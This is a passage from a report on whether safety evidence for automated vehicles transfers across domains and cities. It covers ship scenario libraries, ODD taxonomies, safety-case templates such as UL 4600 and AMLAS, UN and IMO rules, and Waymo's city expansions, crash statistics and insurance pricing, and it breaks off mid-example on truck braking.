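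These projects reused road-traffic methods, and the people who accepted that reuse were other researchers. None of the projects used a road scenario, or a car's result in one, as evidence that a ship, train or aircraft was safe, and none reports a regulator accepting results from the new benchmarks or charts.

The road content probably could not have counted as safety evidence for ships or trains. A motorway overtaking scenario mostly covers lanes, gaps and braking distances, and includes nothing about currents or which ship must give way. The level crossing is a partial exception because the train meets a road user there. Recordings of how drivers behave at crossings could help make the car in that test realistic, but they would provide no evidence about how the train responds.

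Reuse within one domain is more promising. Hake and colleagues suggest rerunning the same catalogue of ship scenarios after a software update or when a certificate is due for renewal.

### Building libraries from ship traffic

Researchers use recorded traffic to check whether ships get into the dangerous situations a chart describes. *Scenario Based Verification and Validation of Automated Driving Vessels* (Akkermann, 2024) applies a method for finding danger at urban road junctions to traffic separation schemes, the marked lanes that keep opposing streams of ships apart. The tracking data showed ships travelling against the flow, cutting across lanes, and leaving a lane and then turning into oncoming traffic.

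Akkermann condensed the world's traffic separation schemes into a simulated test track with twenty types of feature, and planned eight groups of scenarios on it. One group would test which angle, from 5 to 80 degrees, is safest for joining a lane, because Rule 10 gives no figure. Building the track took longer than expected, and Akkermann had no test results to report. Akkermann took the idea of a compact test course from road testing, but had to draw all of its contents from charts, accident reports and records of ship movements.

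Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) generated new ones in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*. They trained a neural network on a year of tracking data from the Singapore Strait to produce new tracks resembling those of real ships on the same routes. They then paired two tracks, shifted one of them in time, and kept the pair if the ships came dangerously close.

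If ship B starts 3 nautical miles from the crossing point, it comes closest to ship A after 15 minutes, at a distance of 0.7 miles. That is too far apart for a tester who wants encounters closer than half a mile. Shifting B's start six minutes earlier puts it a mile further along its track, and the two ships collide without any change to their tracks.

Sun and colleagues report that their network reproduced routes and traffic patterns better overall than the alternatives they tried, and that the method produced varied crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. The individual tracks resemble real traffic, but the number of near misses depends on the time shifts and distance limits that the tester chooses, so a ship's failure rate in these encounters is not an estimate of its failure rate in the strait. Using the method elsewhere requires good local tracking data and setting the limits again.

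Ship scenarios are easier to share if everyone stores them in the same way. DNV's *Maritime Schema* is a set of open file formats for this purpose. One format holds a traffic situation, including the planned route of the ship under test and the paths of the other ships. Another holds the manoeuvre a collision-avoidance system generated in response, and a third holds the ships' simulated movement.

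With these files, two manufacturers could run their systems through the same encounter and compare the results. Suppose the first system passes the other ship at 150 metres and the second at 400. The files would record both distances accurately, but the manufacturers would still have to agree on a minimum safe distance for ships of that size in those waters.

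## Operating-condition definitions and safety-case templates shared across transport

A file in DNV's Maritime Schema can describe one encounter between ships, but an assessor also has to know which conditions a ship's systems can handle. Car engineers define these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), an approach that people working on aircraft and ships have borrowed. Some developers also share templates for the safety case.

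### The ODD moves from roads to aircraft

Willis (2020) reported in *New BSI taxonomy to help fast-track safe automated driving* that the British standards body BSI had published its first ODD taxonomy, a tree of headings under which a developer states what a vehicle can handle. According to the AI Standards Hub, this standard, PAS 1883, sets the minimum headings for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. A Level 3 car drives itself but can prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its ODD. ISO published its international standard, ISO 34503, in 2023.

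According to WMG's 2024 progress report, BSI then based an aviation taxonomy, Flex 1904, on the road taxonomy. It covers drones, air taxis and other aircraft that fly automatically or under remote control. The detailed entries had to change because an aircraft's surroundings depend on its height and the type of airspace. WMG had pointed out in 2023 that a drone would face different scenarios below 1,000 feet, in controlled airspace and above houses.

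The first version transferred very little safety content. BSI's *Operational design domain taxonomy for a future flight aircraft system* (2024) does not cover how to create an ODD, how to assure its safety, or how it relates to the aircraft's capabilities. A drone maker could use the standard to declare that its aircraft flies in winds of up to 10 metres per second, but would need other evidence that it does so safely. The standard also applies only to UK airspace and excludes take-offs and landings on ships and offshore platforms, so it would cover only part of a drone's delivery to a ship.

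BSI replaced this version within months. The second version, *Future flight systems. Operational design domain taxonomy. Specification* (2025), has three categories of attributes, a case study and more worked examples.

### Why ships also have an operational envelope

Maritime regulators kept the term ODD but narrowed its meaning. Their main text is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. Under the code, an ODD belongs to a single system or function, such as a camera that detects other vessels. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which sets out what the ship can and cannot do and includes the ODDs of all the relevant systems.

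According to IACS (2026), the international association of ship classification societies, a working group consolidated the envelope in the draft code in November 2023. In its progress report, WMG said the ODD was widely adopted at sea but acknowledged that ships needed further concepts, including the envelope. It listed aligning the ODD and the envelope as work for the following year.

The road taxonomy and the maritime code have many headings in common, but most of the entries differ.

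| | Road: PAS 1883 | Sea: ODD and operational envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Road types, lanes, junctions | Geographic area, water depth |
| Weather | Wind, rain, snow | Wind, sea state, visibility |
| What the vehicle moves on | Road surface | Water, with the speed and direction of the current |
| Traffic | Kinds and density of road users | Density, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles |
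| Communications | Connectivity | Coverage, delay, bandwidth and backup links |
| Equipment faults | Outside the ODD | Failure or degradation of components |
| People | Outside the ODD | Division of tasks between crew, remote operators and software |

The last two rows show why a ship needs an envelope. A cargo ship can't pull over, and it may have to keep going for days with a broken sensor. Suppose its cameras work only when visibility is above 2 nautical miles, but its envelope allows it to continue on radar alone at up to 8 knots. When fog cuts visibility to 1 nautical mile, the cameras are outside their ODD. The ship slows to 8 knots and stays within its envelope, in what the code calls a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state planned in advance, such as holding its position. If that becomes impossible, the people in charge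 turn to a contingency plan.

A driverless shuttle has one ODD for the whole driving task, so the closest maritime equivalent is the envelope. A supplier's claim that a product is safe throughout its ODD covers the entire driving task for a car, but perhaps only one camera for a ship. An assessor moving between the industries could easily read too much into the maritime claim, much as an engineer could misread a hazard list because "hazard" means different things in aircraft and cars.

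### Warwick's proposal for land, air and sea

WMG, the University of Warwick department that wanted separate safety cases for a system and for each place it operates, also proposed a common framework for all automated transport. Work on the proposal began with a meeting of about 100 people in March 2022. Three working parties then covered the framework, virtual testing and public perception of safety. Most participants were regulators at first, but developers and likely users joined later. By the time WMG published the proposal in March 2023, the participants had held ten meetings and spent more than 200 person-days in discussion.

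The 38 named contributors include British road, air and sea regulators, the self-driving companies Wayve and Oxbotica, the classification society Lloyd's Register and the Port of Dover. No train maker, railway operator or railway regulator is on the list, so "land" in practice means road. The Department for Transport also contributed, but according to a disclaimer, the contents do not represent its policy.

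The proposed process has seven steps:

1. **Create** scenarios from accident records, insurance claims and trials, and from an analysis of how the system's design could lead to a failure.
2. **Format** them in a standard language that developers, regulators and insurers can all read.
3. **Store** them in a library.
4. **Plan** which tests to run in simulation, at a physical test site or in real surroundings.
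5. **Execute** the tests.
6. **Analyse** each result against a definition of safe behaviour.
7. **Decide** whether the scenarios covered enough of the ODD, and build the safety argument.

Nobody could run every possible scenario before approving a system, so WMG adds audits of how the developer works and whether staff at both the developer and the regulator have the necessary skills.

The steps are the same in every domain, but WMG recommends a separate scenario library and set of traffic rules for each. WMG makes the same distinction when it describes what the domains have in common.

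| Common to land, air and sea | Particular to each domain |
|---|---|
| The idea of an ODD and the method for defining one | Detailed ODD entries |
| The process of turning traffic rules into machine-readable form | The rules themselves |
| The method for defining "safe enough" | Safety thresholds |
| The process for qualifying a simulator | How closely its output must match reality |
| Guiding principles for remote operation | Remote-operation standards |

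The left-hand column shows where methods are reused. Whether a particular ferry or drone passes depends on the right-hand column, so each domain would still have to do most of its own testing under a common framework.

WMG argues for the framework on the grounds that the domains face similar problems and have worked on them separately. Its most practical argument is that few people are trained to audit the safety of automated transport and no benchmark qualification exists, but the working parties found that the necessary skills are common to all three domains. A regulator short of auditors could therefore recruit from another industry. WMG also wanted road and sea operators to share reports of near misses, as aviation does.

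By the time of the 2024 progress report, aviation had already borrowed the ODD from road transport. People drafting British and UN rules for automated driving were using aviation's experience of managing safety and qualifying simulators. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was reviewing the law on autonomous flight, much as it had earlier reviewed the law on automated vehicles.

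It is much less clear how much money or testing the framework would save. WMG gives no estimate. The possible global market of £750 billion by 2035 that it cites comes from a forecast for connected and automated vehicles, which doesn't measure the benefit of sharing methods with aircraft and ships. WMG also doesn't take one system from each domain through all seven steps, which would have shown how much work the common parts save. It calls for a common method for defining "safe enough" but doesn't supply one, although that may be the hardest item in the table. The progress report lists standards, workshops, research programmes and a new British law on automated vehicles, but no product that a regulator approved through the common framework.

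Inconsistent use of the term "ODD" is another reason for caution. WMG recommended standard definitions in 2023 so that people in different industries would understand one another, but three years later the maritime code uses the term to mean something else. The maritime definition suits ships well, so requiring regulators to use the road definition might have made the code worse. A short guide to translating between the definitions would probably be more useful than a single definition.

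### Templates for the safety case

Assessors use an ODD to determine where a claim applies. Two templates help developers decide which claims to make. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, covers a whole autonomous product. AMLAS, from the University of York, covers a single component built with machine learning.

UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address, along with many examples of hazards and mistakes. It does not set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The developer chooses the claims and evidence, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported. The title refers to autonomous products in general, but most of the detail concerns road vehicles. A ferry operator could reuse the structure, but would have to add hazards such as a current from astern that makes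 the rudder less effective.

The standard also requires developers to keep checking their claims after deployment, using measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppose a shuttle's safety case assumes that someone steps out less than 12 metres ahead of it in one of every 10,000 situations. If the operator counts 30 such cases in the first 10,000 situations on a new street, the assumption is wrong there. Because the shuttle can stop within 7.5 metres, the operator may discover this before it hits anyone. These checks are a useful safeguard for reused evidence, provided that somebody wrote down the assumption and chose a way to measure it.

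Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published AMLAS in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It takes developers through six stages, each with a ready-made argument pattern:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Turn those into measurable requirements for the model, such as the share of pedestrians it must detect at a given distance.
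3. Show that the data are relevant, accurate and varied enough.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way it was trained.
5. Verify the model with data kept apart from its development.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once installed in the system.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, a demonstration system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. A neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and a second component rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The team trained and tested the system in a commercial driving simulator for a deliberately narrow ODD. They published the software and the complete safety case, and concluded that AMLAS gives high-level guidance but leaves each project to work out the details.

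Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues used the same stages outside road transport in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for an ML Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection and Alert System* (2022). Small satellites can't send every image to the ground quickly, so the system analyses images on board to find wildfires and sends alerts. Its main hazards are missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place.

Both teams reused the chain of claims: the requirements follow from the hazards, the data represent the surroundings, the model meets the requirements, and it continues to meet them after installation. The evidence for those claims was new. The wildfire team needed its own requirements for locating fires, its own satellite images and its own test results, because simulated road scenes with pedestrians could not replace any of them.

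Even the same score would have different consequences. Suppose a car's detector for people and a satellite's detector for fires each miss 5% of their targets in a single image. The car's camera takes ten images a second, so the detector may find a missed person in the next image, although consecutive images look so alike that it may miss the same person repeatedly. If the satellite passes over a forest every six hours, a missed fire can go unreported until the next pass. Both results would appear under the same heading in the template, but an assessor would have to judge them against very different requirements.

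SMIRK is better evidence that AMLAS transfers, because its developers worked outside York. Hawkins and Picardi helped to write AMLAS, so their success shows that the method can cover satellites but is weaker evidence of how easily other people could apply it. Both projects demonstrated how to build a safety case, but neither reports that a regulator approved a product based on one.

### The UN rules for automated driving

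AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that the rules a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 take two forms, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The Global Technical Regulation provides common requirements that countries can write into national law, including countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries that apply a UN Regulation generally recognise one another's approvals, so approval of a driving system could be reused across borders within the road domain.

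UN News reports that manufacturers must use evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, adds that the safety case must cover the entire driving task.

Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, while a summary attached to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. This may be because the two instruments take effect on different dates.

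### The code for autonomous ships

The maritime code for cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Governments will first gather experience with the voluntary code, and the committee planned to start designing that phase at its December 2026 session.

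Under IMO's code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one. The applicant first describes how the ship will operate, then assesses the risks and agrees a test plan with the government of the country where the ship is registered. Testing and final approval follow. A ship can start operating during full-scale tests under a provisional certificate, but only for a stated period and area, and only after its individual systems have passed their tests.

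Under the code, simulation can support this process but should not replace full-scale testing. This is stricter than the approach taken for Ariane 5, whose engineers simulated its flight without the real guidance units.

Approval also depends on assumptions that can change without anyone altering the ship. If a control centre approved to operate one ship remotely takes on a second, the government may need to review the original approval, because the operators now have to divide their attention. A ship's certificate also lapses when the ship moves to another country's register, even if its software, crew and route stay the same. The new country's government should issue a certificate only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. It could presumably examine the old test reports instead of ordering every test again, but it isn't bound by the earlier decision.

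### Whether either admits evidence from another domain

GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN rules mentions no special route for evidence from ships or aircraft. The chapters on approval and software in IMO's code don't provide one for evidence from other kinds of transport, but they don't rule such evidence out. Both sets of rules may still allow it. Under the UN rules, a car maker could cite an operating system's aviation record in its safety case and argue to the authority that the record is relevant. Under IMO's code, a shipowner can propose other test methods for the government to approve.

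The maritime code accepts methods from other industries. It refers applicants to IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, and to a hazard analysis technique used in many industries. It is stricter about results. Under the code, developers should test and assure the robustness of software "within that domain of use". The maker of an obstacle detector could therefore submit the detector's record on cars to explain how it works and where it tends to fail, but the shipowner would still have to test it on the ship, among waves, spray and other vessels.

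## Self-driving systems moved to new cities and to trucks

A driverless taxi that moves from Phoenix to San Francisco uses the same software and sensors under mostly the same traffic rules. Its developer therefore has much better grounds for relying on old results than a shipowner with a car's obstacle detector, which has to work among waves and spray. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has made such moves repeatedly. It publishes its mileage and crash rates for each city, and these provide more measurements than any other case in this field.

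### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes how the company prepares its software for new cities. It accompanied Waymo's first driverless operations in Miami and its plans for Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo first compares how its software drives in the new city with an established baseline, which also helps it identify what is unusual about the city. Engineers refine the software where necessary, validate it again in simulation and on real roads, and send the changes to the fleet in regular releases. Waymo writes that each new city needs fewer refinements than the last, but it doesn't say how many.

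A self-driving system can perform poorly in a new city without local refinement. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving program to imitate recorded drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated traffic in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in only 42% of scenarios. The researchers then let copies of the program practise driving with one another on Singapore's road map, using local speed limits and traffic density, and the success rate rose to more than 90%.

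Each scenario lasted nine seconds and the program was far simpler than a commercial system, so the 42% figure does not predict how a real taxi would perform. The researchers could adapt the program without any recordings of Singapore's drivers, but they needed those recordings to measure how realistically it drove. A developer may therefore be able to train a system without local data but still need that data to test it.

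Waymo judges whether a release is ready against twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out on the company's behalf. Six concern how the car drives:

- its predicted collision rate per million miles, compared with human drivers
- its ability to avoid collisions that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, sober driver
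- its compliance with traffic rules
- its behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people
- its performance in situations that could cause severe injuries
- how often it stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements verification, handling of known bugs, management of remaining risks, and monitoring of cars in service.

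The criteria apply to every release, but many of the targets depend on where the cars will drive and how many there will be. Waymo does not publish the targets in this paper, so outsiders can learn what the company measures but not what results a release needs to pass.

Waymo reuses evidence in these reviews. Its evaluators combine tests of the new release with driving data from earlier releases, provided those data remain "behaviorally relevant and in scope". How much they rely on each can depend on how much the system has changed. Requiring old data to be relevant is sensible, but Favarò and colleagues give no rule for deciding when they no longer are.

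The people who accept this evidence all work for Waymo. The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects the release. The board also decides which new conditions to allow, how gradually to introduce the software, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles among cities. For example, if two cities both get rain that the operational design domain (ODD) covers, but one gets much more of it, the board can allow fewer miles in the wetter city until it knows more.

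### What California had to approve again

In California, Waymo also needs permission from two public bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk. The Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service. Before expanding its operating area, Waymo must file an amended application with the DMV. If the expansion would materially affect how Waymo protects passengers, the company must also send the commission an updated passenger safety plan.

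The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out the history of these approvals.

| Area | DMV approval | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | Before December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula and San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
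| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

Waymo's last two expansions changed almost nothing in its ODD except the area covered. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) and *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) both include all road types, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. Both exclude driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. San Diego already fit that description, but California counts geography as part of the ODD, so Waymo had to apply again.

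Waymo's position is close to the state's. In both filings, it calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments and says it completes a thorough validation before driving without a human in any new area.

The most recent request took much longer than the two before it. It covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, as well as new territory, and the commission's staff suspended it for further review, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it prevents children from riding alone and how it protects riders during major disruptions. They approved the plan in August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision, compared with two months for the San José expansion.

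San Diego's public transport agency objected to the expansion because it feared that stalled Waymo cars would block buses and trolleys. It cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example. The commission's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely, and that they could only check whether the passenger plan met the commission's rules. The commission therefore approved the expansion without making its own assessment of Waymo's driving. The DMV did assess the driving, but the filings include only its decision and not the evidence for it, so readers can't tell from them how many of the test miles were driven in San Diego.

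### Crash rates by city

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The table shows the rate per million miles of crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
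| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Injury crash rates for human drivers vary between cities much more than Waymo's do. The human benchmark in San Francisco is over three times the one in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest. A percentage reduction measured in one city is therefore a poor predictor for another. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to the Los Angeles benchmark predicts 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's actual rate there is 0.86. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would have been a much better guess.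 Five cities are too few to establish a rule, but any percentage reduction relative to human drivers depends on how the local humans drive.

Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. It instead uses human crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That share may differ from place to place.

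Some differences remain. The benchmarks leave out freeways. The mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmarks also can't reflect the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the cities has much snow, so neither side of the comparison covers it.

An independent study confirms the overall result, but its results for individual cities differ. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

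San Francisco thus has the largest reduction in Waymo's table but the smallest of the three big cities in the institute's. Both results can be right because the comparisons cover different years and different kinds of crash. An assessor deciding which city's results best support an expansion elsewhere would first have to decide which crashes matter.

### How a change of conditions weakens a clean record

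Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a serious crash. If its true rate were 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, we would expect three over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely, so statisticians call 0.03 per million miles the 95% upper bound on the fleet's crash rate.

This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.03. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that calculating such a probability needs a Bayesian method, in which the assessor first states what they believed before seeing the tests.

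Suppose the fleet then moves to a city where heavy rain at night makes up 10% of its miles, up from 0.1%, and the crash rate within each kind of weather stays the same.

1. The fleet drove 0.1% of 100 million miles in heavy rain at night, which is 100,000 miles.
2. It had no serious crash in them, so the upper bound for those conditions is 3 crashes per 100,000 miles, or 30 per million.
3. In the new city one mile in ten has such conditions, so they alone could contribute 3 × 0.10 / 100,000 miles, or 3 serious crashes per million miles driven.

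The bound has risen from 0.03 to 3 per million miles, making it a hundred times weaker. Human benchmarks for serious crashes in Waymo's five cities range from 0.10 to 0.39 per million miles. The old bound is below all of them, but the new one is more than seven times the highest, so it can't show that the car is better than a human driver.

The same calculation works for any number of conditions. If qᵢ is the share of the new miles that condition i will take up, and nᵢ is the number of old miles driven in it, then

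bound = 3 × max(qᵢ / nᵢ)

The clean record is consistent with up to about three expected crashes in the old miles. A cautious assessor assumes that all three belong to the condition where they would most raise the estimated crash rate in the new city, the one with the largest qᵢ / nᵢ. In the example, this ratio is 0.027 per million for dry roads and ordinary rain and 3 per million for heavy rain at night, so heavy rain at night sets the bound.

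The bound is weaker because the old record includes little driving in heavy rain at night, not because the car has become more dangerous. The car may be excellent in those conditions. The fleet has driven 100,000 miles in them and would need 10 million to bring the bound back to 0.03 per million. Collecting the rest through ordinary driving in the new city would take another 99 million miles, almost as many as in the entire old record. Driving mainly on nights with heavy rain, or testing in a simulator that reproduces those conditions credibly, would be much quicker.

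If the fleet has never driven in a condition, nᵢ is zero and the data put no bound on the crash rate in that condition. This is roughly true of Waymo's record for snow, so a claim about safety on snow-covered streets would have to rest on other evidence.

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. For Los Angeles, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin the bound is 0.14, slightly below the benchmark of 0.17. In Atlanta it is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22, so Atlanta's record is too short to show by itself that Waymo causes fewer serious crashes there than people do. It is still reasonable to think so, but only because of the miles driven in other cities, and on the assumption that Atlanta resembles them.

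Testers of systems that act on demand, such as protection systems, ought to run each class of demand in proportion to how often it occurs in service, but in practice the test and service profiles may differ. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) derives a confidence bound for that case that errs towards overstating the chance of failure.

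Any method of this kind requires data that a developer may not have on how often each condition occurred in the old city and will occur in the new one. It also requires a good way to divide conditions into classes, which the developer may lack too. A single "rain" class may group afternoon drizzle with a nighttime downpour, but if the classes are very narrow, each contains few miles from the old city and the bound becomes too weak to be useful. Engineers have to judge which differences affect the car, because the statistics don't determine how to divide the classes.

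Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer a Bayesian method for cases where an assessor has good reason to think that the new setting is no worse than the old. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, and the car has completed 200 summer scenarios without failure. The assessor is then 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%.

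The gain then levels off, because it depends on how confident the assessor is that summer is no worse than winter, and more winter driving can't increase that confidence. The method also requires a move towards easier conditions. A developer moving from dry Phoenix to a city with frequent heavy rain would find it hard to assume that the new conditions are no worse.

Waymo's mileage caps make sense because they limit the expected number of serious crashes early in a deployment. If the crash rate is at most 3 serious crashes per million miles, the expected number for a fleet limited to 10,000 miles in its first weeks is at most 0.03. If those weeks go well, the developer can justify a larger cap. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) formalizes this reasoning. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle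 Software* (2026), the method links each stage of a deployment to the probability of driving without failure for a limited period ahead, so that exposure stays small while confidence is low.

### Pricing a city with no record

Insurers face the problem in a very practical form, because they have to set a price before a city has any driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance technique called credibility weighting. The insurer estimates a city's crash rate as

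estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

where Z, the credibility weight, lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the number of miles driven in the city. It also rises when real differences between cities are large compared with the random variation within each one.

Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. They include every crash that happened while Waymo's software was driving and that the company had to report to the federal regulator, however minor and whoever was at fault, so the crash rates are much higher than injury rates.

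| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate per million | Weight Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Phoenix's own record gets less than half the weight in its estimate, even with almost 47 million miles. In Austin, nearly nine-tenths of the estimate comes from the four-city average of 5.59.

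The differences between the cities are probably smaller than the table suggests. Jang did not have each city's mileage for the period and instead divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025. This method undercounts miles in cities where the service was growing fast. Austin's total mileage almost doubled between Waymo's December figures and the June 2026 totals. If Jang had used each city's share of the miles driven in those six months, Austin's rate would be about 5.7 instead of 10.15, and Phoenix's about 4.5 instead of 2.90. The true shares for Jang's period probably lie between these two sets of shares.

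For a city with no record, Jang adds a measure of its similarity to other cities. A neural network was trained on 5,239 small areas in seven cities, each about 460 metres across, using their road layouts, land use, population and past crashes by human drivers. It placed areas with similar human crash rates close together. Boston is most similar to San Francisco, scoring 0.87 out of 1, so a forecast for Boston relies mostly on data from San Francisco. Miami is also closest to San Francisco, at 0.80, and Denver is closest to Austin, at 0.76. An advantage over an engineer's hunch is that a regulator can check exactly which earlier cities support the forecast and how strongly.

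The forecasts are very uncertain, with Jang's 95% range for Miami running from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimates are 0.68 for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all well below the lowest rate in any city where Waymo already drives. Nothing about the three cities explains this gap, which probably arises because the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by roughly six. Including it would give estimates between about 4 and 7, in line with the existing cities, so an insurer should not use the published estimates without this correction.

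Jang also tested the approach by predicting each city's crashes using only data from the other three. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Cities differ, with no measure of similarity | −28.2 |
| Cities differ, with the learned measure of similarity | −30.2 |

Allowing cities to differ helped a great deal, but knowing which cities resemble each other did not. Four cities are too few to be conclusive, however. In simulations that assumed the learned measure of similarity was correct, Jang found that it would take about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting its benefit over a simpler measure.

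There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the network learned from crashes by human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. So a city where many people drive into lampposts at night will have a high human crash rate but may be no harder for Waymo.

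Boston and Denver also have snowy winters. The model includes rain and fog but not snow, and the four cities its data come from get very little snow. Even if Boston's streets are similar to San Francisco's, the model's forecast applies at best to the months when the streets are clear of snow.

### New vehicles, trucks and off-road sites

A developer that changes the vehicle alters the system as well as its surroundings. In a mild example, Waymo applied the same ODD and most of the same passenger safety policies to the Ojai as to its existing Jaguars, but it still needed approval from both Californian bodies. Favarò and colleagues write that a substantial change, such as new sensors or a new base vehicle, can lead Waymo to hold reviews in addition to the twelve criteria.

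Moving from taxis to trucks is a bigger change than moving to a new city. Waymo used its driving system in both its taxis and a freight service, Waymo Via. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) write in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that the freight service used some of the same safety methods, but they leave it out of the company's safety case because a safety case has to describe a particular use. Waymo's covers the whole taxi service, including dispatching, rider support and roadside assistance, as well as the driving software. The company therefore claimed to share technology and methods between cars and trucks, but not that its verdict on the taxis applied to the trucks. The paper explains methods and gives no test results for either.

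The taxi record would be of limited use to a truck operator anyway, because Waymo compares its crashes with human driving on surface streets, while long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways. The value of a test result also depends on the vehicle's physics. Suppose a detector reliably finds a stopped car 100 metres ahead, and the vehicle is travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) and takes half a second to start braking.

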